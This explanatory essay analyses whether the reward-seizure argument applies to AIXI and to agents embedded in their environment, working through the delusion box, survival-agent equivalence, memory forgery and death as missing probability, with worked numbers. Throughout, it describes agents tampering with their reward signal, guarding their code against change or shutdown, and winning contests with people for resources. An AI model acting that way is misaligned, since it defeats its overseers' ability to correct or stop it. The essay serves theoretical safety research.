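# Does the reward-seizure argument hold for universal agents that are part of their environment?

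## The reward-seizure argument for an agent outside its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and learns to collect more reward. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the theoretical extreme of this idea, an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate its choices exactly, but theorists use it as a reference point. If even AIXI would do something harmful, making an agent more intelligent would not fix the problem.

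One prediction about AIXI is that it would behave harmfully. Reward reaches an agent through a reward channel, such as a wire, a sensor or a memory cell. An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to wirehead, that is, to set the signal itself instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. It then has a reason to spend effort and resources on channel protection, which means keeping anything from interrupting the signal. These two predictions together form the reward-seizure conclusion.

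AIXI, however, is outside the environment it acts on, while any machine that people build will be part of its environment. To determine whether the conclusion still holds for such a machine, we need the exact original argument and the steps that assume the agent is outside.

### The loop and the formula

At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the string of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write $\nu(e_{1:t}||a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar means that the environment takes the actions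 as inputs and assigns them no probability.

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones at once. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so it is one hypothesis about the environment. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$. Under the simplicity prior, a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 of its weight. AIXI learns because programs that fail to reproduce the history so far drop out of the sum. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until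 the last step $m$. The alternating operators on the left average over what the environment might send and pick the best action at each future step.

A shorter notation does the same work. Let $\xi$ be the weighted mixture of all the environments $\nu_i$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}||a_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(e_{1:t}||a_{1:t})$$

The $w_i$ are positive weights that sum to at most one. The value $V^\pi_\xi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $\xi$, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value. If the future has no last step, we multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Some programs stop printing percepts, so the probabilities in $\xi$ can sum to less than one, which makes $\xi$ a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution.

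### From reward to seizure

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal only through what it observes. Michael Cohen explained the reasoning with a thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

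1. Two hypotheses explain every reward so far. On the distal hypothesis, reward is the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, reward is the number the camera sees. While nothing comes between box and camera, the two make identical predictions.
2. A capable learner keeps both hypotheses in play, unless it starts with an overwhelming prejudice against the proximal one.
3. A cheap experiment separates them. If the agent slides a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis.
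4. Given the proximal hypothesis, the best plan is to control what the camera sees. This is wireheading.
5. Someone could remove the paper or switch off the machine, and a comet could destroy both. An agent with a long horizon gains from every reduction in such risks. This is channel protection.
6. People need the same energy and infrastructure for other purposes, such as growing food, and would try to stop the agent. A sufficiently capable agent wins that contest.

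The experiment has only one possible outcome. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that when people send a reward to mark something as satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the sending itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion. Training the agent out of this conclusion is also difficult. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that people would have to deliver this correction through some physical signal too, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits the evidence. He left open whether many such corrections could make the hypothesis complex enough for the agent to ignore.

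The agent would go as far as step 5 because its objective doesn't penalize effort. In Cohen's example, an agent can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, and it takes the action that does so. According to a popular account of the paper in The Decoder, the same reasoning applies to resources, since more energy can always lower the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people pose to the camera.

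### Six assumptions

The paper's argument rests on six assumptions. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through them one at a time and explains how each could fail.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. Cohen's illustration is an agent that talks with a depressed patient: it could hardly outdo a human therapist without guessing as well as one about the causes of the depression.
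2. Such an agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on the result. Cohen takes this to be the normal outcome of progress, though he has himself designed a pessimistic agent, on paper, that violates it.
3. The agent has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis over the proximal one. A chess program probably violates this. "Reward comes from winning" is a far shorter hypothesis than one that describes Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records wins.
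4. The experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little. This fails for myopic agents, which care only about the next few rewards, because any experiment then eats up much of the time that counts.
5. Where no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about. Cohen thinks a physical box that seals in the agent and its human operator for a whole training episode could supply such an argument.
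6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if the game is winnable at all.

Cohen does not consider these assumptions equally safe. Using credences he deliberately tilted toward optimism, he gave a 40% chance that the rational-learning assumption fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that careless developers run. He gave a 30% chance that the cheap-experiment assumption fails for at least 30% of them, and only a 5% chance that the game-winning assumption fails for even 1%. These figures are one researcher's judgments. Several of the assumptions also contain words like "likely" and "probably", so this argument about an idealized agent is informal, and its conclusion can be no firmer than its assumptions.

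The following assessment of AIXI is an inference from its formula, not a theorem. AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction, since its mixture covers every computable hypothesis and its planning already counts the value of information. The third can be expressed as a number using the simplicity prior. The fourth and fifth depend on the environment, not the agent. An agent with unlimited computation almost automatically meets the sixth.

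With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Suppose honest work yields 0.6 per step, worth 60 in total, and control of the channel would yield 1 per step. Suppose also that AIXI considers only the two hypotheses and that a test gives up one step's reward, 0.6. If the proximal program is 5 bits longer than the distal one, AIXI gives it a probability of 1/33. The expected gain from testing is then 40/33, about 1.2, which is more than the 0.6 given up, so the test is worthwhile. If the proximal program is 40 bits longer, as it might be for a chess player, the expected gain falls below a ten-billionth, and no test that gives up a noticeable amount of reward is worthwhile.

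The most common objection to the argument, made by Alex Turner, is that trained systems need not aim at reward, because training by reward only selects among policies and the selected policy may pursue something else. Cohen replied in the interview that an agent placed in a series of new video games has to treat the score as evidence about its goal, and that doing so amounts to pursuing reward. This dispute about trained systems does not apply to AIXI, whose formula includes reward in the square bracket.

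### Idling against protecting

The step from wireheading to protection is the one that embedding disturbs most, and a small calculation makes it concrete. The numbers are illustrative. An agent has seized its channel and receives a reward of 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.99. At every step there is a 0.01 risk that something interrupts the signal for good, after which the reward is 0. If the agent idles, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $0.99^t$ because of discounting, and for another factor of $0.99^t$ because the signal must last that long. The total is

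$$V_{\text{idle}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50.$$

Now let the agent spend ten steps with no reward at all on walls, backups and guards that cut the risk to 0.001 from then on. During those ten steps the old risk still applies, so

$$V_{\text{protect}} = (0.99 \times 0.99)^{10} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.999} \approx 0.82 \times 91 \approx 74.$$

Protection is much better than idling when the work takes ten steps, and it would still be better if the work took 29. Further protection adds less. Cutting the risk again, from 0.001 to 0.0001, raises the value from 91 to 99, which justifies at most seven more unrewarded steps, and no amount of protection can raise the value above 100. But a reward maximizer has no other use for its resources, so once the signal no longer needs its attention, it will devote them to protecting the channel even for a small gain.

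The result depends heavily on the horizon. With the same risks and the same ten steps, protection beats idling only when the discount factor is above about 0.978, a horizon of roughly 45 steps. Cohen makes the same point about agents that maximize only their next five rewards.

The calculation also answers an objection raised in the interview, that a clever program could more easily change a line of its own code to fix its reward at the maximum than take over the world. Cohen agreed that this would be easier but denied that it would be enough, because an agent that did only this would expect people to notice and shut it down the next day. In the example, an agent that only hacks its own memory counts as idling.

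### What the separation hides

Everything so far has assumed Cartesian separation, meaning that the agent and its environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist with a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is running him. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* traces the separation to AIXI's hypotheses, which let only sensory bits and action bits pass between the agent's reasoning and the world.

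Demski and Garrabrant build their account of embedded agency on the same picture. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, he never has to think about himself, and he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications that she faces and Alexei does not:

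- she has no well-defined input and output channels;
- she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it;
- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
- her parts are of the same kind as the parts of everything around her.

AIXI is an Alexei. It is uncomputable while the environments it considers are computable, so no hypothesis in its mixture contains AIXI itself. (A reflective oracle, a device that answers probability questions about programs that can consult the same device, is one way to remove this mismatch.)

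Even the instruction to take the best action causes problems for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that can read its own source code searches for proofs about what it would get from each. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability, it can prove that taking the ten yields nothing. So it takes the five, and since it never takes the ten, the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" counts as true. More thinking does not help, because the proof is valid. AIXI avoids this problem only because its actions come from outside the world it models.

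The reward-seizure argument depends on which dangers AIXI can foresee. The mixture contains many programs in which someone cuts the wire at noon and the reward is 0 from then on. AIXI can give such a program weight, compare plans under it and give up some reward to prevent the event. It cannot foresee damage to itself in the same way, because the formula has a maximization for every future step, and each one assumes that the agent will still be there, choosing by the same rule. A program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input, so it can change what an action brings about but not which action the agent picks.

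Participants in an online debate about AIXI turned this into a game about overheating. A machine runs AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. The machine and a partner each earn 2 if they cooperate. The machine can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, who then gets nothing, but finding the exploit takes a heavy computation that heats the hardware. The partner therefore watches the temperature and defects if it rises, which leaves both with 1. A sensible player would avoid the computation and earn 2. AIXItl runs through an enormous number of programs before every move, so it always overheats and earns 1. One reply was to add heat sensors so that AIXItl observes the temperature. A version with an explicit channel for heat might do better, but AIXItl as defined has no action that means "compute less", because its program,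 not its output, determines how much it computes.

Damaged memory gives the closest parallel to reward seizure. Suppose a cosmic ray can flip bits in the memory where AIXItl carries out its predictions. AIXItl may learn that the contents of that memory track its calculations, but it will still plan as though the calculations will be correct whatever happens to the memory. Critics in the same debate therefore argued that it would place no value on a shield. Yet one of these critics readily accepted that AIXI would use radiation to flip bits on its own input wire if that raised the reward. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, also start from the fact that real memory is part of the environment, which can therefore modify it. They show that when this can happen, only truly random behavior is optimal in certain environments.

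A defender of AIXI answered that the mixture includes programs that simulate a physical world containing a machine whose outputs match AIXI's almost perfectly. Experience can raise the weight of these programs, and in some of them reward stops when the machine is smashed. AIXI could then avoid the smashing without identifying itself with the machine. The critics replied that even in these programs the machine's output is an input from outside, so the formula goes on choosing actions after the machine is gone. The two points are compatible. AIXI can represent a hardware failure that stops its reward, because the effect on its inputs is the same as that of a cut wire, but it cannot represent a failure that changes its choices. It may also get little evidence about fatal damage, which it can suffer only once.

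The idle-or-protect example shows how this blindness affects the agent's choices. The following is an inference from the formula, again with invented numbers. Suppose half of the 0.01 risk comes from the wire and half from damage to the agent's own processor, and the agent leaves the processor's half out of its planning. It then values idling at about 67. It values spending ten unrewarded steps to cut the wire's risk to a tenth at about 82, but values spending them to cut the processor's risk to a tenth at only about 58. It therefore wireheads and protects the wire but not the processor, although with both risks counted, protecting the processor would be worth 53 against 50 for idling.

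Placing an agent inside its environment can therefore break the argument in different places, and three questions locate the break in each model.

1. Is there still a reward channel? An agent with a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its own percepts, plainly has one. An agent that is only a pattern within a larger computation may not.
2. Can the agent represent threats to itself, or only threats to the signal? Protection can extend no further than the dangers that enter the agent's calculation.
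3. Can the agent find the plan and carry it out? AIXI searches every sequence of actions without limit and counts on executing its choice. An embedded agent has finite computation, and it may be uncertain what it will do next.

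## Agents that can rewrite their inputs and lose their code

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) departs from AIXI in two steps. The first leaves the agent outside its environment but gives it a device that changes what it perceives, which is enough by itself to produce wireheading. The second moves the agent's code into the environment, where events can alter or delete it, so the agent also has a reason to protect its code.

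### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. At step $t$ the inner environment produces a percept $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the percept that the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent itself writes the function $d_t$. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment can never read the program in the box. The box stands for anything in the real world that lets an agent tamper with its inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward. The sheet of paper in Cohen's thought experiment also lets an agent tamper with its inputs.

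*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a version of this model with two reward numbers. A principal, the person the agent is supposed to serve, assigns an inner reward $\check{r}$ to the state of the world. The agent sees only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where the function $d_s$ is part of that state. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every $\check{r}$. An agent like AIXI maximizes $r$, and its formula does not include $\check{r}$.

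When does a reinforcement learner start using the box? Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let $\bar{r}$ be its mean reward per step when it does not use one. If the agent programs the box to return 1, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. If the agent works honestly, it gets $\bar{r}$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. So

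$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P, \qquad v_{\text{honest}} \le P\,\bar{r} + (1-P).$$

The box is certainly the better choice once $P > P\,\bar{r} + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 when the mean honest reward is 0, about 0.67 when it is 0.5, and about 0.91 when it is 0.9. An agent that already earns a high reward needs more evidence because it has less to gain from the box. At a mean reward of 1, the threshold is also 1, and the agent has no reason to switch.

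These thresholds are the latest points at which the agent switches, because the derivation assumes the worst case for trying the box, in which the attempt earns nothing if there is no box and honest work earns the maximum. Less extreme assumptions lead to the inference that the agent switches earlier. Suppose that honest work earns 0.9 per step whether or not a box exists, a failed attempt loses one step's reward, the discount factor is 0.99, and one attempt shows whether the box works. Trying the box is then worthwhile when $P$ exceeds about 0.08, because success raises the reward at every later step.

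The agent doesn't know at the start that its actions have two parts, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument requires. In their later paper on memory, Orseau and Ring point out that a reward learner stops exploring in some environments. An agent that stops too early could therefore never find the delusion box.

In this model, the inner environment cannot change the program in the box and nothing can harm the agent, so the agent has no reason to protect the channel. In the idle-or-protect example, the risk of interruption would be 0, and idling would already be worth the maximum of 100. The delusion box therefore supports the conclusion that the agent would seize its reward channel, but not that it would go on to protect it.

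### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four universal agents that differ only in what they count as utility and how they weigh future steps.

| Agent | What earns utility | Weight of future steps | Uses the box constantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest percept | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, once only | Halves with every step | Yes |
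| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of the next percept | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | All on one distant step | No |

The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can program the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. Suppose this sequence takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 13. Because the weight halves with every step, the agent prefers the box once the box's probability exceeds $2^{3-13}$, or 1/1024. This agent needs far less evidence than the reward learner. The box loses its advantage only if the agent can reach the goal in as few steps without it.

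The prediction-seeking agent always bets on the most likely next percept. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it can predict environment $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of $q$. For an environment with a prior of $2^{-1000}$, that is about a thousand errors. The class of environments that contain a box has a higher prior than any single member, and if that prior is $2^{-20}$, about twenty errors are enough to convince the agent that a box exists. It then programs the box to output something easy to predict and stops trying to understand the inner environment.

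The box has no such appeal for the knowledge-seeking agent. If the box returns text that the agent wrote, every environment with a box fits that text equally well, so the agent rules none of them out. Only percepts from the inner environment can distinguish the true environment from the others. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

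This result is narrower than it looks in the table. Ring and Orseau argue only that an agent with full knowledge of its environment "will not consistently use" the box, which leaves room for occasional use, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau also said in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In an environment with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he conceded one could call self-delusion. He, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter were then finishing a paper on a successor that works in all computable environments with randomness and does not have this defect.

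The knowledge-seeking agent avoids wireheading because it has no reward to fake. It is not a counterexample to the reward-seizure conclusion, which concerns agents that maximize reward.

The reinforcement learner has an advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents because it can fool itself by overwriting only the reward, while they must replace what they see. Since it can leave the rest of the percept alone, it could go on noticing threats while wireheading. Ring and Orseau compare its behavior to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world.

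### Code that the environment can change

In the same year, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that can modify their own code in an environment that can read the code but not write to it (*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*). They tested these agents with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but only if it changes itself into something that can act in just one default manner. An agent that maximizes utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot recover.

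With the earlier invented numbers, honest work is worth 60 in total, while the gambit yields the maximum of 100 if its promise is true and nothing if it is false. A reward-maximizing agent accepts the gambit if it gives the promise a probability above 0.6. It values its own intelligence only as a means to reward.

A delusion box changes the outcome, because an agent that already sets its own reward to 1 has nothing to gain from the gambit and something to lose. It would accept only if the offer also removed a danger it couldn't remove itself. This too is an inference.

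In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can write to the agent's code as well as read it. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposal for its own next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. AIXI's formula takes for granted that the agent will be there to choose at every step, so Ring and Orseau replace it with

$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v(h', c(h'))\,\big].$$

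Here $h$ is the history so far, and $h'$ is that history extended by the action $a$ and the percept $o$. The utility is $u$, and $w$ is the weight of that step. The environment returns a program $c$ inside $o$, and $c(h')$ is the action that this program will choose. The agent no longer assumes that its future self will choose well. If the environment might return a program that does nothing, the agent counts the reward from doing nothing.

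This closes most of the gap in AIXI's foresight, which covered its wire but not its processor. The modifiable agent can represent the loss or corruption of its code and compare plans by how likely they make it. One gap remains. The code is in the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it, so the agent cannot foresee damage to that device. (A later model also has the environment compute the agent.)

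*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges the future by the agent's current utility function. The formula above appears to meet both requirements, since $c(h')$ anticipates the consequences and $u$ stays the same throughout. For a reward learner with a delusion box, however, $u$ is the number that comes out of the box, so the agent would protect its code from bad changes in order to keep wireheading.

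### How a reward maximizer comes to resemble a survivor

Ring and Orseau introduce a fifth agent, the survival agent. It earns utility 1 at every step at which its code is the same as its original code, and 0 otherwise. They then argue, in what they call Statement 6, that the optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The argument applies to a special case with three conditions:

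- Only two programs are possible, the agent's original code and a "simpleton". The simpleton always sends the same action to the inner environment, always makes the box output 0 and always keeps itself as the next program.
- The information about the true reward can reach the agent through the rest of the percept, even while the box overwrites the reward itself.
- The agent has full knowledge of its environment and nothing left to learn.

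Both agents weigh future steps in the same way, so the argument only has to show that the reward is 1 at exactly the steps where the code is intact.

1. If the code is intact, the agent acts optimally. It programs the box to return 1, and the reward is 1.
2. If the code has changed, the simpleton is running. The box returns 0, and the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 if and only if the code is intact. The two utility functions agree, so the same actions maximize both.

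The match isn't quite exact, because the survival agent is defined using the code that the environment returns at the end of a step, whereas the argument uses the code that ran during the step. Taken literally, this definition makes the agent care about one more step at the end of its horizon, which matters only when a danger arises at the last step.

Ring and Orseau call their observations "statements" and "arguments" rather than the more rigorous theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a paper on agents whose utility depends on a learned model of the world, similarly says that the arguments that three of the four agents will use the box "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". It adds that the arguments do not depend on details specific to AIXI.

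### What each condition contributes

Ring and Orseau say the argument has a more general meaning, and that real reward learners with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They don't explain what happens when a condition fails, so the following is inference from their definitions.

With more than two possible programs, a reward of 1 no longer shows that the original code is running, because a very short program that only sets the box to 1 would earn just as much. The reward learner would be indifferent to being replaced by that program and would prefer a replacement that lasted longer. With the discount factor of 0.99 and the risk of 0.01 per step from the idle-or-protect example, an idling wireheader's future is worth about 50. A replacement that also keeps the reward at 1 but faces a risk of 0.005 is worth about 67. The reward learner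 accepts this replacement, while the survival agent refuses it because its code would change. Reward learners therefore protect their code only as long as their reward depends on it.

If the box hid the true reward information, using it could blind the agent to danger. Ruling this out matters little in Statement 6, because an agent that fully knows a deterministic environment can calculate what it would have seen, but it matters for an agent that still has to observe its environment. Suppose such an agent switches off the box every tenth step to look, and earns 0.5 instead of 1 on that step. Its average reward falls to 0.95, but if looking cuts the risk from 0.01 to 0.001, its future is worth about 86 instead of 50. It accepts rewards below 1 while its code is intact, so the equivalence fails. A survival agent in the same position would keep looking, since it loses nothing by doing so.

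Ring and Orseau call it reasonable to assume that an agent without full knowledge will behave similarly to the optimal agent and should match it in the limit. That assumption is harder to accept than the argument for the optimal agent, and one of their own results counts against it. They describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action, and then restores it. After enough evidence, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful. Similarly, a learning reward maximizer may learn too little about what destroys its code, or it may avoid harmless things forever.

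Statement 6 also assumes that the inner environment cannot interfere with the box. If it could, intact code would no longer guarantee a reward of 1, and the equivalence would fail. The agent would have a stronger motive for protection, because it would have to guard both its code and the box.

Any reward learner in this model therefore still wireheads once it becomes confident enough that a box exists. If the environment can destroy its code, a wireheading agent also has a reason to protect that code. The equivalence with the survival agent requires all three conditions, but this reason remains if any one of them fails, provided that some possible replacement programs would end the reward.

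The model does not support the further claim that the agent must take resources from people. Ring and Orseau write that the goal-seeking agent could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate with the environment to reach a safe state where it could use the box undisturbed. A reward learner should have the same options. The best option depends on the environment, and conflict with people follows only where eliminating threats is safer than both hiding and negotiating.

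The other agents show that self-protection doesn't require wireheading. A knowledge-seeking agent with vulnerable code must also stop the environment from modifying it, since a simpleton learns nothing. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes this agent somewhat more timid, but they argue that it cannot be a mere survival agent, because staying intact does not guarantee that it learns anything. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to live longer, but letting that information in causes prediction errors.

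### Memory that the environment can alter

The environment can alter a real agent's memory just as it can alter its code. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, discussed earlier, assumes that the environment can write the agent's memory but not its code. At each step, the environment gives the agent its whole remembered history, which may be true or forged.

An agent can sometimes detect a forgery because the record contains an action the agent would never have taken. But Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can evade this check indefinitely by repeatedly letting the agent act for a while, cutting part of the new record and changing the last remaining observation. The agent can't detect these changes because the record always matches what it would have done.

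A trustworthy clock stops this trick, because the record becomes too short. According to a further argument, not a full proof, forgeries can still deceive a reward learner with such a clock an unlimited number of times in some environments. The learner can stop exploring and settle into a routine, which the environment can predict and write into a false past. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable, so an environment could deceive it only a finite number of times.

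In the random-behavior result, the environment returns the same blank memory and a reward of 0 as long as the agent repeats one particular action. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory in the same way, so it earns 0 forever. An agent that picks one of two actions by tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average. Unlimited intelligence doesn't help the deterministic agent, because it can't remember that its last attempt failed.

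These results complicate the second half of the reward-seizure conclusion, because an agent with unreliable memory may not know whether it has already secured its reward channel, and may respond to a threat that somebody invented. Orseau and Ring suggest that altering an agent's memory might be an especially effective way to change its behavior, along with giving it a goal or a reward function.

They also define agents that know their memory may be false. Such an agent can control its memory only by controlling its environment, and its utility depends on what that memory contains. By inference, a reward maximizer of this kind can wirehead by arranging for its memory to record a high reward. It then has the same reason to guard its memory as the earlier agent had to guard its code.

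## AIXI when missing probability is read as death

Ring and Orseau had to rewrite AIXI's formula before the agent could foresee the loss of its code. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI already estimates the probability of its own death. Its mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can sum to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent will receive no further percept.

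### Why some probability is missing

The shortfall comes from programs that stop printing percepts because they halt or get stuck in a loop. If a quarter of AIXI's weight is on programs that have printed their last percept, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 0.75.

AIXI cannot simply discard the programs that stop, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will go on printing (the halting problem). A better-designed mixture would not help either. AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. If the probabilities always summed to one, the algorithm could also approximate each of them from above, by subtracting its estimates for the alternatives from one. The mixture would then be computable. But every computable predictor of binary sequences fails on some computable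 sequence, such as the one in which each new symbol is the one the predictor considers less likely.

Semimeasures avoid this problem. As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains universal members that dominate every other member, meaning that they give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given member assigns to it.

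### Death as the end of the percepts

Martin and colleagues define the measure loss of an environment $\mu$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, as

$$L_\mu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha).$$

The missing probability is the chance that $\mu$ returns no percept. The agent dies when this happens, because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept to choose the next action. The definition is very general, since every sequence of death probabilities matches some semimeasure.

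*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares this with a more familiar definition, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. The paper converts any environment $\mu$ into an environment $\mu'$ with such a death state by adding a death percept that has reward 0 and is permanent once it occurs. This percept gets exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ sum to one. The paper then proves that every policy has the same value in both environments, because the histories that exist only in $\mu'$ add only zero rewards to the sum. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although its definition never mentions death.

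The result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. The AIXI formula quoted earlier counts only programs that print every percept up to the last step $m$, so a program that gives a reward of 1 for three steps and then stops contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues use a recursive value function, which counts each reward as it arrives and would count a total of 3 from the same program. Jan Leike and Hutter had already proved that the two versions can differ when the mixture is over semimeasures.

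### Why shifting the rewards matters

Adding the same constant to every reward normally changes nothing, because it raises the value of every policy equally. If the agent can die, however, it collects the constant only while it is alive. It follows from the value function that adding $c$ to every reward gives

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + c\,T,$$

where $T$ is the policy's expected lifetime, with later steps discounted. A positive $c$ favors policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative $c$ favors policies that end its life sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, since zero stays zero.

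Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment from the start:

- If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0.
- If rewards are always negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

Both proofs compare the value of certain death, which is 0, with the value of staying alive, so neither theorem covers actions that only risk death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of such an action. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but at each step there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1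 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. By the same arithmetic, the agent would choose action 2 if its reward were more than 3, despite the risk of death at every step.

### The wireheaded agent in two reward ranges

The following application to the idle-or-protect example is an inference. Suppose the risk of 0.01 per step is now a risk of the wireheaded agent's own death, and the agent can still cut it to 0.001 with ten unrewarded steps of work. Death is worth 0, just as a lost signal is, so idling is still worth 50 and protecting 74. AIXI therefore has a reason to protect its processor as well as its wire, if its mixture assigns the right amount of missing probability to processor failure.

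If we subtract 1 from every reward, rewards lie between −1 and 0. A wireheaded agent and a dead one then both earn 0 per step, so idling is worth 0. Protecting gives a reward of −1 for each step of work, about −9 in total after allowing for discounting and the chance of dying, and gains nothing, so the agent idles. If we subtract a smaller number $k$ instead, the advantage of protecting shrinks gradually as $k$ grows, and protecting is still the better choice as long as $k$ is below about 0.73.

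The agent still has a reason to protect itself from dangers that leave it alive. If someone cuts the wire, the agent earns −1 at every later step, so idling is worth about −50 and protecting itself about −26. But certain death is worth 0, which is better than both, so an agent with a fallible wire and a reliable way to destroy itself would destroy itself.

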